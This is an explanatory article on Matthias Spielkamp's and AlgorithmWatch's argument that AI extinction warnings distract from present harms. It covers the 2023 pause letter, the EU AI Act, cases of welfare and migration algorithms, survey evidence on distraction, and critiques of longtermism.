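# Matthias Spielkamp's critique of AI extinction warnings and the 2023 pause letter

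## What did the 2023 warnings say, and what did Spielkamp object to?

Matthias Spielkamp is the founder and executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decisions and their effects on people's rights. Since 2023 Spielkamp has criticised warnings that artificial intelligence could escape human control and end humanity, arguing that they distract regulators and the public from the damage AI systems already do and from the companies answerable for it. Other critics of the AI industry make versions of this argument, which is part of a longer dispute among researchers over whether to prioritise existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) or present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies.

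Much of Spielkamp's 2023 critique concerns what a law should contain, and Spielkamp has spent years close to lawmaking. According to AlgorithmWatch, Spielkamp has master's degrees in journalism and philosophy, edits the *Automating Society* reports on automated decisions, and has testified before committees of the European Parliament, the German Bundestag and the Council of Europe. Spielkamp was a member of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, from 2020 to 2022, and sat on the advisory council to Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises online platforms, from 2024 to 2026. Frauke Kreuter and Christof Horn date AlgorithmWatch to 2016 in MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2023). According to CPDP's speaker biography, *Matthias Spielkamp*, the organization's stated aim is for algorithms and AI to strengthen justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability instead of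 surveillance, control and punishment.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model, in mid-March 2023. About a week later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories of this pause letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose it if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write common safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that any system following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories did not ask for a halt to AI development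 in general.

They also wanted a good deal of law. Their list of minimum measures includes:

- new regulatory authorities for AI, and the tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power;
- watermarks and similar marks that help people tell synthetic material from real;
- a system of audits and certificates;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

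The letter's reasons range from near-term to speculative. It first raises the questions of whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. It then turns to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and to the loss of control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Its first note, which supports the claim that AI poses profound risks, cites both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues that became a standard reference for critics of large language models who focus on present harm.

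More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the pause letter at first, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and by 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories requested no particular measure. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement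 might open up discussion.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. It also lists the chief executives of the three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Goudarzi put the total at more than 350. None of those three executives appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, whose proposed pause would have stopped their companies' most important work. The suspicion that AI companies gain from talk of doom therefore applies much more obviously to the extinction statement than to the pause letter, though Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI, did sign the letter.

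Neither group dismissed present harms. The sentence that people signed didn't mention them, but in the same press release the Center for AI Safety called it crucial to address the negative effects that people around the world already feel, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks.

### AlgorithmWatch's reply

AlgorithmWatch responded with a statement mainly demanding that the European Union regulate general-purpose AI, the EU's term for models that can serve many different uses, such as those behind chatbots. AlgorithmWatch called the speculation about language models and doom a red herring. It said warnings that such models might end humanity were "devoid of any foundation" and the product of a political strategy. Spielkamp said horror scenarios are "designed to distract us from the systems' dangerous impacts" and steer attention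 and energy towards risks that are, as far as anyone knows, extremely unrealistic, such as the systems getting out of control.

AlgorithmWatch's statement dates from the spring of 2023. It took its demands from an expert brief, which Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* dates to 13 April, and it described the European Parliament as still working on the position it adopted in mid-June. AlgorithmWatch named the pause letter and declined to support it, but did not mention the extinction statement, which may not yet have existed. In the remarks quoted there, Spielkamp did not criticise either document by name. The explicit objections to the letter come from AlgorithmWatch and its head of policy, Angela Müller, and it would be wrong to attribute them to Spielkamp, even though he ran the organisation.

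AlgorithmWatch's statement also took the technology seriously. It called the new models a huge step forward and said that dismissing them as gigantic calculators would play down their risks too. The risks it had in mind were discrimination, breaches of privacy, exploited workers in the global south, energy use, monopoly, and a flood of cheap fake news and manipulative images that could poison public debate. The pause letter also lists propaganda as a risk.

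Three claims sit close together in the passage on extinction, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

AlgorithmWatch called the warnings baseless, which is a claim about technology. Spielkamp's wording was slightly weaker: he called the risk extremely unrealistic. A risk can be extremely unrealistic without being baseless, so somebody who thinks that even a small chance of human extinction deserves serious work could accept Spielkamp's wording and still sign the extinction statement. AlgorithmWatch offered no technical argument for either version.

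In its statement, AlgorithmWatch called the warnings strategic, which is a claim about motives, but did not say whose strategy it meant. Müller came nearest to doing so, with a remark about private people and their profit interests. That might fit a chief executive, but it fits badly with the many academics who signed the pause letter and had no AI company to protect. Even a self-interested warning may be correct, so proof of bad motives would not settle whether the danger is real.

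The claim of diversion is about effects, so the signatories' sincerity doesn't settle it. Of the three claims, it matters most for policy, because attention and legislative time are limited, and it is also the one that can be tested with evidence about news coverage, budgets and laws. The pause letter's demands for regulators and liability count against a crude version of it. Holger Hoos, an AI researcher in Germany who signed the letter, said in the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI* that the point of the pause was to understand the weaknesses of current systems and work out what regulation they need. But even a letter full of regulatory proposals can leave the public remembering only the part about machines taking over.

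AlgorithmWatch's objection to the pause was more practical. Müller said that companies such as Microsoft, Google and Meta had already invested billions, and that a six-month break would do nothing about the harm their products had set in motion. It would instead strengthen a monopoly on defining "ethical" AI, which would benefit private people without democratic legitimacy. One reason AlgorithmWatch gave for not supporting the letter was that it traced the scenarios to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions.

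Müller's point about legitimacy holds for one part of the letter. The signatories wanted the laboratories to help write the safety protocols, which would have given the companies a say in what "safe" meant. But they also wrote that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and they asked for new public authorities. The two sides were closer on who should have the final say than the tone suggests. They disagreed about whether to stop the next generation of models first, and whether the danger that justified stopping was real.

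### An older argument about automated decisions

Spielkamp's distraction argument predates the pause letter. It appears in his German article *Diese Auswahl ist im System nicht möglich* ("This selection is not possible in the system"), which the Forum Umwelt und Entwicklung, a network of environmental and development groups, printed in its circular 1/2023. The core of the text probably dates from about 2019, since Spielkamp counts 35 years from an American rule of 1984, although some of the notes refer to publications from 2023. According to the article's opening summary, debates about artificial intelligence distract from the decisive questions and chiefly serve the interests of companies.

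In this article, the distraction Spielkamp complains about is the term "artificial intelligence", not talk of extinction, because the term makes statistical procedures look comparable to human thought. He writes that a computer that beats a person at chess has no intentions, creativity or autonomy. He prefers to speak of automated decision-making, in which people develop a model of a decision and software carries it out. An automated car may learn to recognise obstacles better, but its developers decided that it should avoid them. People are therefore always responsible for the consequences. Spielkamp regards the phrase "the computer decided" as either a sign of helplessness or a deliberate misrepresentation by whoever uses the system.

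The main example is SABRE, an airline booking system that IBM began developing for American Airlines in 1957 and that other airlines later used. American Airlines then manipulated it to show travellers American's flights ahead of cheaper ones. Its president, Robert Crandall, told the US Congress that this advantage was the competitive reason for building the system. The US government responded in 1984 with a rule requiring operators of such systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how they weighted them. Spielkamp calls this probably the world's first regulation of algorithms, and complains that people now often get less information about systems that affect far more important rights.

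This article makes the 2023 statement easier to follow. If a machine has no intentions and a person is always responsible for its decisions, talk of AI "getting out of control" looks like a grander version of "the computer decided", and it again benefits the company that built the machine. The argument is weak where it moves from responsibility to control, because people may be fully responsible for a system and still be unable to stop it, as the owners of a chemical plant are responsible for an explosion. The pause letter's signatories worried about control, but they did not deny responsibility and they asked for liability.

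### What AlgorithmWatch wanted instead

Instead of a pause, AlgorithmWatch proposed a set of obligations in the AI Act, then a draft EU law on artificial intelligence. It adopted five points from the expert brief, which the AI Now Institute in New York had published with researchers from other organisations. One of them was Gebru, who had also co-written a paper that the pause letter cites. Another 55 experts and nine organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, signed the brief.

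The brief argued that the definition of general-purpose AI should be broad and cover more than chatbots. It said the models carry risks of their own that nobody can remove at the point of use, so the law should cover a product's whole life, starting with the original development, and make developers accountable for their data and design choices. Developers should not be able to use a standard legal disclaimer to shift responsibility to customers who lack the access and resources to deal with the risks. Lawmakers should also not endorse narrow tests that companies could pass by ticking boxes.

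AlgorithmWatch added in a note of its own that businesses and public authorities that build somebody else's model into their services are responsible for how they use it, but that this does not release the model's maker from responsibility. This repeats the German article's argument, but with two responsible parties instead of one.

For the rest of 2023 Spielkamp and AlgorithmWatch worked on the draft law. In September he and Markus Beeko, who led Amnesty International in Germany, wrote to the German ministers in charge. Their open letter, *Offener Brief 28.09.23* (Beeko and Spielkamp, 2023), urged the ministers not to let the Act become full of loopholes and to keep the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. They shared this position with 150 civil society organisations. By November some member states wanted to exempt generative AI, which produces text and images, from any regulation.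 AlgorithmWatch condemned this as highly irresponsible in *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023), because the dispute put the whole Act at risk. Negotiators reached a deal in December, and a week later Spielkamp discussed the Act's achievements and difficulties in the podcast with Kreuter and Horn.

### What the AI Act came to require

The exemption failed, and the Act now puts duties directly on the companies that make general-purpose models. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that they must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their training content. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also address risks to cybersecurity and fundamental rights, as well as the risks of harmful manipulation and loss of human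 control. The law therefore regulates developers, as AlgorithmWatch asked, but it also covers loss of human control, a risk Spielkamp had called extremely unrealistic.

Most of the EU's AI Act deals with particular uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and a class of high-risk uses that includes software for sorting job applications and for credit scoring. The duties for general-purpose models started in 2025, but the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only since August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has moved other dates, which the Commission sets out in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

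| Date | What applies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Xinhua |
| February 2025 | Eight of the nine bans | European Commission |
| August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose providers, without enforcement | Soares |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties and of the bans; chatbots must identify themselves as AI, and deepfakes need labels | Xinhua |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban: AI that generates non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | European Commission |
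| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses (postponed) | European Commission |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (postponed) | European Commission |

The postponed rules are the ones most relevant to the job applicants discussed in the German article, while duties about loss of control are already enforceable. The timetable doesn't show why lawmakers chose that order, though defenders of the distraction argument might cite it. The duties now in force also cover manipulation and fundamental rights.

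The Commission's AI Office has considerable new powers on paper. It can demand documents and access to models, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for the makers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents such providers. It has also opened a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on other companies' models.

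Enforcement capacity is a weaker point. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The newsletter is published by the Future of Life Institute, which issued the 2023 pause letter.

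## Does talk of extinction divert attention from present harms?

Spielkamp wants regulators to deal with harms that mostly happen in benefit offices, job advertisements and immigration files, often through software far simpler than a chatbot.

### What the present harms look like

The most serious European case came to light in 2019. In *Algorithmic discrimination*, an explainer for AlgorithmWatch, Pia Sombetzki describes how the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles for child benefit fraud. Officials could penalise a family on the basis of a suspicion drawn from the system's indicators. Tens of thousands of families, many with low incomes or dual citizenship, had to pay back years of benefits. Most of them fell into poverty, and more than a thousand children went into foster care.

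The family branch of the French welfare system gives each recipient a suspicion score and uses it to choose whom to check. It processes the data of more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). A low income, unemployment and disability benefits all raise a person's score. Fifteen organisations challenged the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on grounds of data protection and non-discrimination, and ten more had joined them by January 2026. AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), which announced an online form for reporting such cases, goes further than La Quadrature and links the scores to many automatic cancellations of benefits.

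German law would do little for the victims of a similar system. The country's equal treatment act doesn't cover public bodies, as Sombetzki points out, and associations cannot sue on behalf of a group. People who suspect discrimination must produce evidence about software they know nothing about. AlgorithmWatch wants lawmakers to give associations a right to sue. A parliament distracted by talk of extinction would neglect unglamorous reforms like this one.

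State use of AI is also growing in immigration. Köver and Biselli (2026), in *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, recall that Germany's migration office introduced dialect recognition from 2017: an applicant gives a speech sample and the software returns a presumed origin. A bill that the cabinet adopted in July 2026, and that the Bundestag was still debating in late November, would go much further. Welfens, Flesch and Quante (2026), in *Germany's Draft Law on AI in Migration Raises Rights and Bias Concerns*, describe its main powers:

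- Authorities could use personal data to train and test AI systems. With safeguards, this includes data on religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation.
- They could analyse completed cases for patterns. One of the government's own sample questions is whether people with certain names typically come from a certain region.
- Where they doubt an applicant's evidence, they could automatically compare it with public internet sources, including social media.

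The German government bases its case on scarce staff and on what its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026) describes as a steadily rising number of applications. Welfens and colleagues accept that offices are short of staff but note that first-time asylum requests fell from 330,000 in 2023 to roughly 130,000 in 2025.

More than 30 organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International and the German Red Cross, oppose the bill in its current form. Reuter (2026) reports in *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* that they want tighter data protection, independent evaluation, and disclosure of which systems the authorities use and why. They complain that the bill doesn't require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, an instrument that Spielkamp and Beeko asked ministers to defend in 2023. They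 also warn of "automation bias", in this case the tendency of asylum officials to trust a machine's output too much. Spielkamp had earlier raised the same concern in his complaint about "the computer decided".

Concentration of power is harder to show through individual victims. AlgorithmWatch's *Risks and Dangers Coming With AI* uses the example of German public administration, where many federal authorities and nearly all the states depend on Microsoft products. These products work reliably only as long as Microsoft updates them, and switching to another supplier is expensive. In the same piece, Spielkamp says that digital companies form monopolies that create major risks for political opinion-forming and critical infrastructure, and he asks for more market diversity.

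Only some of these harms have already happened. The German bill isn't law, and dependence on Microsoft is mainly a risk of later harm. AlgorithmWatch has also revised one of its worries. In 2023 it warned of a flood of cheap fake news, but it now writes that AI-generated misinformation has "so far, hardly influenced elections", though people do use generative AI to deceive voters. In practice, then, "present harms" means known harms plus risks that resemble them. That's a reasonable category, but it is less clearly separate from speculation than the phrase implies.

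The Dutch scandal broke in 2019 and German dialect recognition is older still, so talk of extinction in 2023 cannot have caused the neglect that allowed them and could at most have slowed the remedy.

### The same objection, for different reasons

Other critics made a similar argument to Spielkamp's in 2023. At the end of March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their two co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper answered the pause letter in a joint statement. They disliked the letter's use of their paper to support a warning about machines with "human-competitive intelligence", because they had argued in it that people too readily see a mind behind fluent text. They wanted attention on exploited workers, the taking of data, synthetic media, the concentration of power, and transparency from the companies that build the models.

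Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also objected, but her concern was market power. In a 2023 report, she and Amba Kak argued that a handful of companies control the data and computing power AI depends on, and that policy should confront this directly.

These three arguments reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Spielkamp argues that people must answer for what a system does because they decide what it does. "Stochastic Parrots" relies partly on a view of what language models are. West's reasoning hardly depends on what the models can do. Models have become far more capable since 2023, which weakens any objection that rests on their limits. It doesn't weaken West's argument and arguably strengthens it, since more capable models give their owners more power.

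*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes another version of this argument, from the global South. It warns that wealthy countries' existential framing draws capital into the digital economy at the expense of people whom that economy already harms. It also finds the usual focus on immediate harms inadequate, which most European critics do not.

The objection also has supporters in industry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserve full attention. This counts against the idea that talk of extinction simply serves the companies. A company that sells AI may benefit from warning of a distant catastrophe, but it may benefit just as much from dismissing one, particularly if the warning leads to limits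 on its next model.

Yoshua Bengio, who signed both 2023 appeals, replied that societies should deal with present and future risks together and that much of the necessary regulation serves both. He has since chaired the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that covers bias, privacy, jobs and market concentration alongside loss of control. In June 2023 the Center for AI Safety endorsed a few existing policy proposals that it expected to reduce both kinds of harm, including AI Now's calls for legal liability and for scrutiny of general-purpose models from the start of their development. AlgorithmWatch had made similar demands that spring.

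Measures against extinction risk and present harms overlap substantially for general-purpose models, because audits, documentation and liability apply to the same companies whichever harm one fears most. There is little overlap for the French welfare score. Testing whether a frontier model might escape control would not explain to a disabled claimant why an inspector called, and a pause in training systems stronger than GPT-4 would not have changed the score.

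### The argument as premises

Swoboda and colleagues turned the distraction argument, as it appears in the press, into explicit steps. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the group is not neutral. In slightly shortened form the argument runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - b. technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves;
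   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - d. political leaders aim their legislative proposals at possible future developments.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and both need evidence. For each effect, the authors ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it takes attention away from present harms.

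Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the authors see no evidence that warnings caused this. They find it more plausible that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. To the objection that executives dominate the warnings, they reply that academics, politicians and others also signed the extinction statement, and that executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played down risks.

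Their case on corporate framing is weaker. They mention that Google took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, which suggests that companies worry about immediate damage to their brands. They also cite a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators. Neither example rules out such framing, because a company can fix an embarrassing product and still steer a parliamentary hearing towards superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans in most domains).

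The main crux, in premise 2, is whether attention is zero-sum. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it often isn't, because worry about one large risk can lead people to look at others. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about present harm might fund the removal of biased and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about AI takeover might consider useless.

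Spielkamp could drop the claims about investment and executives and argue only that attention is limited and that talk of extinction takes some of it away from present harms. The second point depends on where that attention would have gone without such talk. It may hold for parliamentary time but not for public concern, so each needs separate evidence.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. They assigned participants to read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*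 so that the groups' headlines differed in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. If the distraction argument holds for the public, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the difference. The P value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, indicates how easily chance alone could produce a gap that large. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

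| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

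Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one clearly differs from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in perceived impact in the second experiment, is the only result that looks like distraction. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. The headlines about existential risk did raise people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

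The paper's title makes a somewhat stronger claim than these numbers support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes's wording in a University of Zurich summary fits the data better than the title does, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Participants in the experiments read a handful of headlines once, after a year of heavy press coverage of the 2023 appeals, so the experiments could measure only the effect of a few more headlines, not that of the original coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which bills to work on. Voters might stay just as worried about biased hiring software while their parliament stops working on it, and a survey of voters would not detect that change.

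Extinction talk may not hold people's attention very well, which is another reason to doubt that it has captured the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see little connection between such stories and their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical motive to talk about present harms, whether or not they care about those harms.

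### News coverage and money

Press coverage gives the distraction argument some support. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their claim that alarmist coverage of AI often follows existential themes. But a large share of the headlines doesn't show that other stories disappeared, because coverage of AI as a whole grew enormously after ChatGPT.

Critics of the warnings also got plenty of media coverage. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, discusses a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article a week later that was dismissive of the same fears. Swoboda and colleagues observe that such criticism has appeared widely in the media but hardly at all in academic journals. Newspapers therefore don't seem to have shut out the critics, although columns about whether extinction is a distraction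 also draw attention to extinction.

Evidence on money is scarcer. Swoboda and colleagues report that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding and that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. But their evidence dates from 2023, soon after the appeals, and grants often run for several years, so a shift in funding might not yet have been visible. Some money may also have been diverted even if funding held steady, because these organisations might otherwise have grown faster. To settle the question, someone would have to track individual funders over time to see whether money for one cause replaced money for the other.

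### Legislators' time

By late 2023, according to *Big bang, low bar*, existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the summit emphasised existential risk but consider this normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits focus on warming rather than local air pollution.

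*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords warned that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from immediate issues. The committee responsible did not rule out catastrophe. The warning can support either side, because the peers thought the risk of distraction was real enough to mention, but they were evidently still paying attention to immediate issues themselves.

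California is Swoboda and colleagues' best example. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it did not address the dangers of smaller, specialised systems. These decisions are nearly the reverse of what the distraction argument predicts. Newsom did sign a narrower law on catastrophic risk in 2025, so the state has now legislated on both. Their other main example, President Biden's executive order on AI, is weaker now. The order covered bias, fraud and job losses, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and this deregulation did more damage to federal work on present harms than talk of extinction had.

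The German migration bill suggests something similar, since both lawmakers and critics paid attention to it. The ministry justifies the bill by citing efficiency, security and a lack of staff, not superintelligence. Civil society groups did run short of time, but only because the ministry gave them about a week to comment on the first draft, as Welfens and colleagues report. The Bundestag's interior committee then scheduled an expert hearing for 23 November 2026.

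The postponement of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include migration and asylum, gives defenders of the distraction argument a stronger case. Records of committee hours, lobbying meetings and staff assignments could show whether work on loss of control over AI contributed to the delay.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a new appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Bengio, Hinton, Wozniak and public figures from the American left and right signed it.

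Parts of it read like a concession to the critics. The short preamble mentions people becoming economically obsolete and losing freedom, civil liberties and dignity, and lists extinction last. The demand for public support also addresses Angela Müller's complaint about private people without democratic legitimacy.

The 2025 statement's demand, though, is further from AlgorithmWatch's position than the pause letter's demands were. Several of the legal measures in the pause letter would have helped people harmed by existing systems. The 2025 statement contains only one demand, about a technology that its signatories hope nobody will build yet. Governments could adopt it in full without stopping the French welfare office from calculating 13 million scores a month.

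## Why does AlgorithmWatch reject superintelligence and longtermism as guides to policy?

AlgorithmWatch published its fullest case against building policy around superintelligence, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, in September 2025, a month before the Statement on Superintelligence appeared. In it, lead author Michele Loi, a philosopher, and co-authors Angela Müller and Spielkamp object to longtermism and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

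Loi and his co-authors begin by conceding that AlgorithmWatch takes the long-term risks of highly powerful AI systems seriously. Two years earlier, the organisation had called warnings about the end of humanity baseless and described longtermism as an ideology that neglects harm to people alive today. Loi and his co-authors, however, accept longtermism's moral starting point, that future people matter and deserve a decent world. They don't say which long-term risks they mean, and they still contrast AI's concrete harms with "imagined catastrophes". But they now disagree with longtermists mainly about how much weight the far future should get and how anyone could work that out.

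AlgorithmWatch criticizes strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) distinguishes this from the milder view that people should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Most of AlgorithmWatch's objections apply only to the strong version.

### Technological determinism

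Loi and colleagues argue that people who talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities comparable to those of humans, tend to assume that technology advances inevitably. This assumption turns a guess about the future into a given that policy must work around, although governments could promote or prevent AGI like any other outcome. People then debate how to align superintelligence with human values instead of asking which systems they want, who should build them, and under what limits.

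The best example Loi and colleagues give is Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. A chief executive gains from making a product look unstoppable. The charge of assumption without evidence fits their other main example less well. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that current trends in AI would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. That argument may be wrong, but it is an extrapolation from measured trends.

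The charge of determinism fits campaigners against AGI least. In a note, Loi and colleagues cite an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky as a pessimistic kind of determinism, but its title includes the words "We Need to Shut it All Down", a demand that makes sense only if he believes AI development can be stopped. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), which had published the pause letter, told EU negotiators that letting companies police themselves would not protect fundamental rights, and that makers of general-purpose AI should not escape their duties through loopholes. One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, has since helped to found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which complains that a handful of corporations are deciding everyone's future.

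A review of academic papers also supports the objection. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as investment, chips, data centres and politics. Most took rising capability as a given. The review excluded the blogs, books and reports in which much of this debate happens, and its search dates from September 2024. Still, a paper that predicts the loss of human control by 2100 without mentioning who pays for the computers leaves out people whose decisions could prevent it.

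### False precision

Longtermists often rely on expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If an action has even a 1 percent chance of affecting virtually endless future generations, its expected value exceeds that of anything that matters only to people alive now. Loi and colleagues object that these probabilities are opinions. Because AGI has no record comparable to a coin's past tosses, researchers ask experts what they think and put the answers into the formula as if they were measurements.

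Governments also lack data on nuclear war, but they can't ignore it for that reason. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley suggest using near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and technological trends. They add that it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. Expected-value theory doesn't require frequencies either, since its standard version has used personal degrees of belief since the 1950s. AlgorithmWatch needs such judgements too, because an authority that assesses a new system before using it has no record of that system's harms.

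The same chapter turns rough guesses into precise numbers. Shulman and Thornley take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century of 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. They combine these into a 17 percent risk, convert that into 1.85 percent per decade, and conclude that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, some ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Ord's AI figure is one guess (50 percent for AGI by 2120) multiplied by another (20 percent for catastrophe if it arrives). If the AI figure were 1 percent instead of 10, the total would fall from 17 to about 9 percent. Shulman and Thornley do call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three.

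The problem gets worse when the calculations involve very small probabilities and very large populations. Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways of spending $100 with buying malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000. The table shows their results for two of their three estimates of the number of future people. The smaller one, 10^14, corresponds to 10 billion lives per century for a million years.

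| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 are to come | Lives saved if 10^18 are to come |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million |

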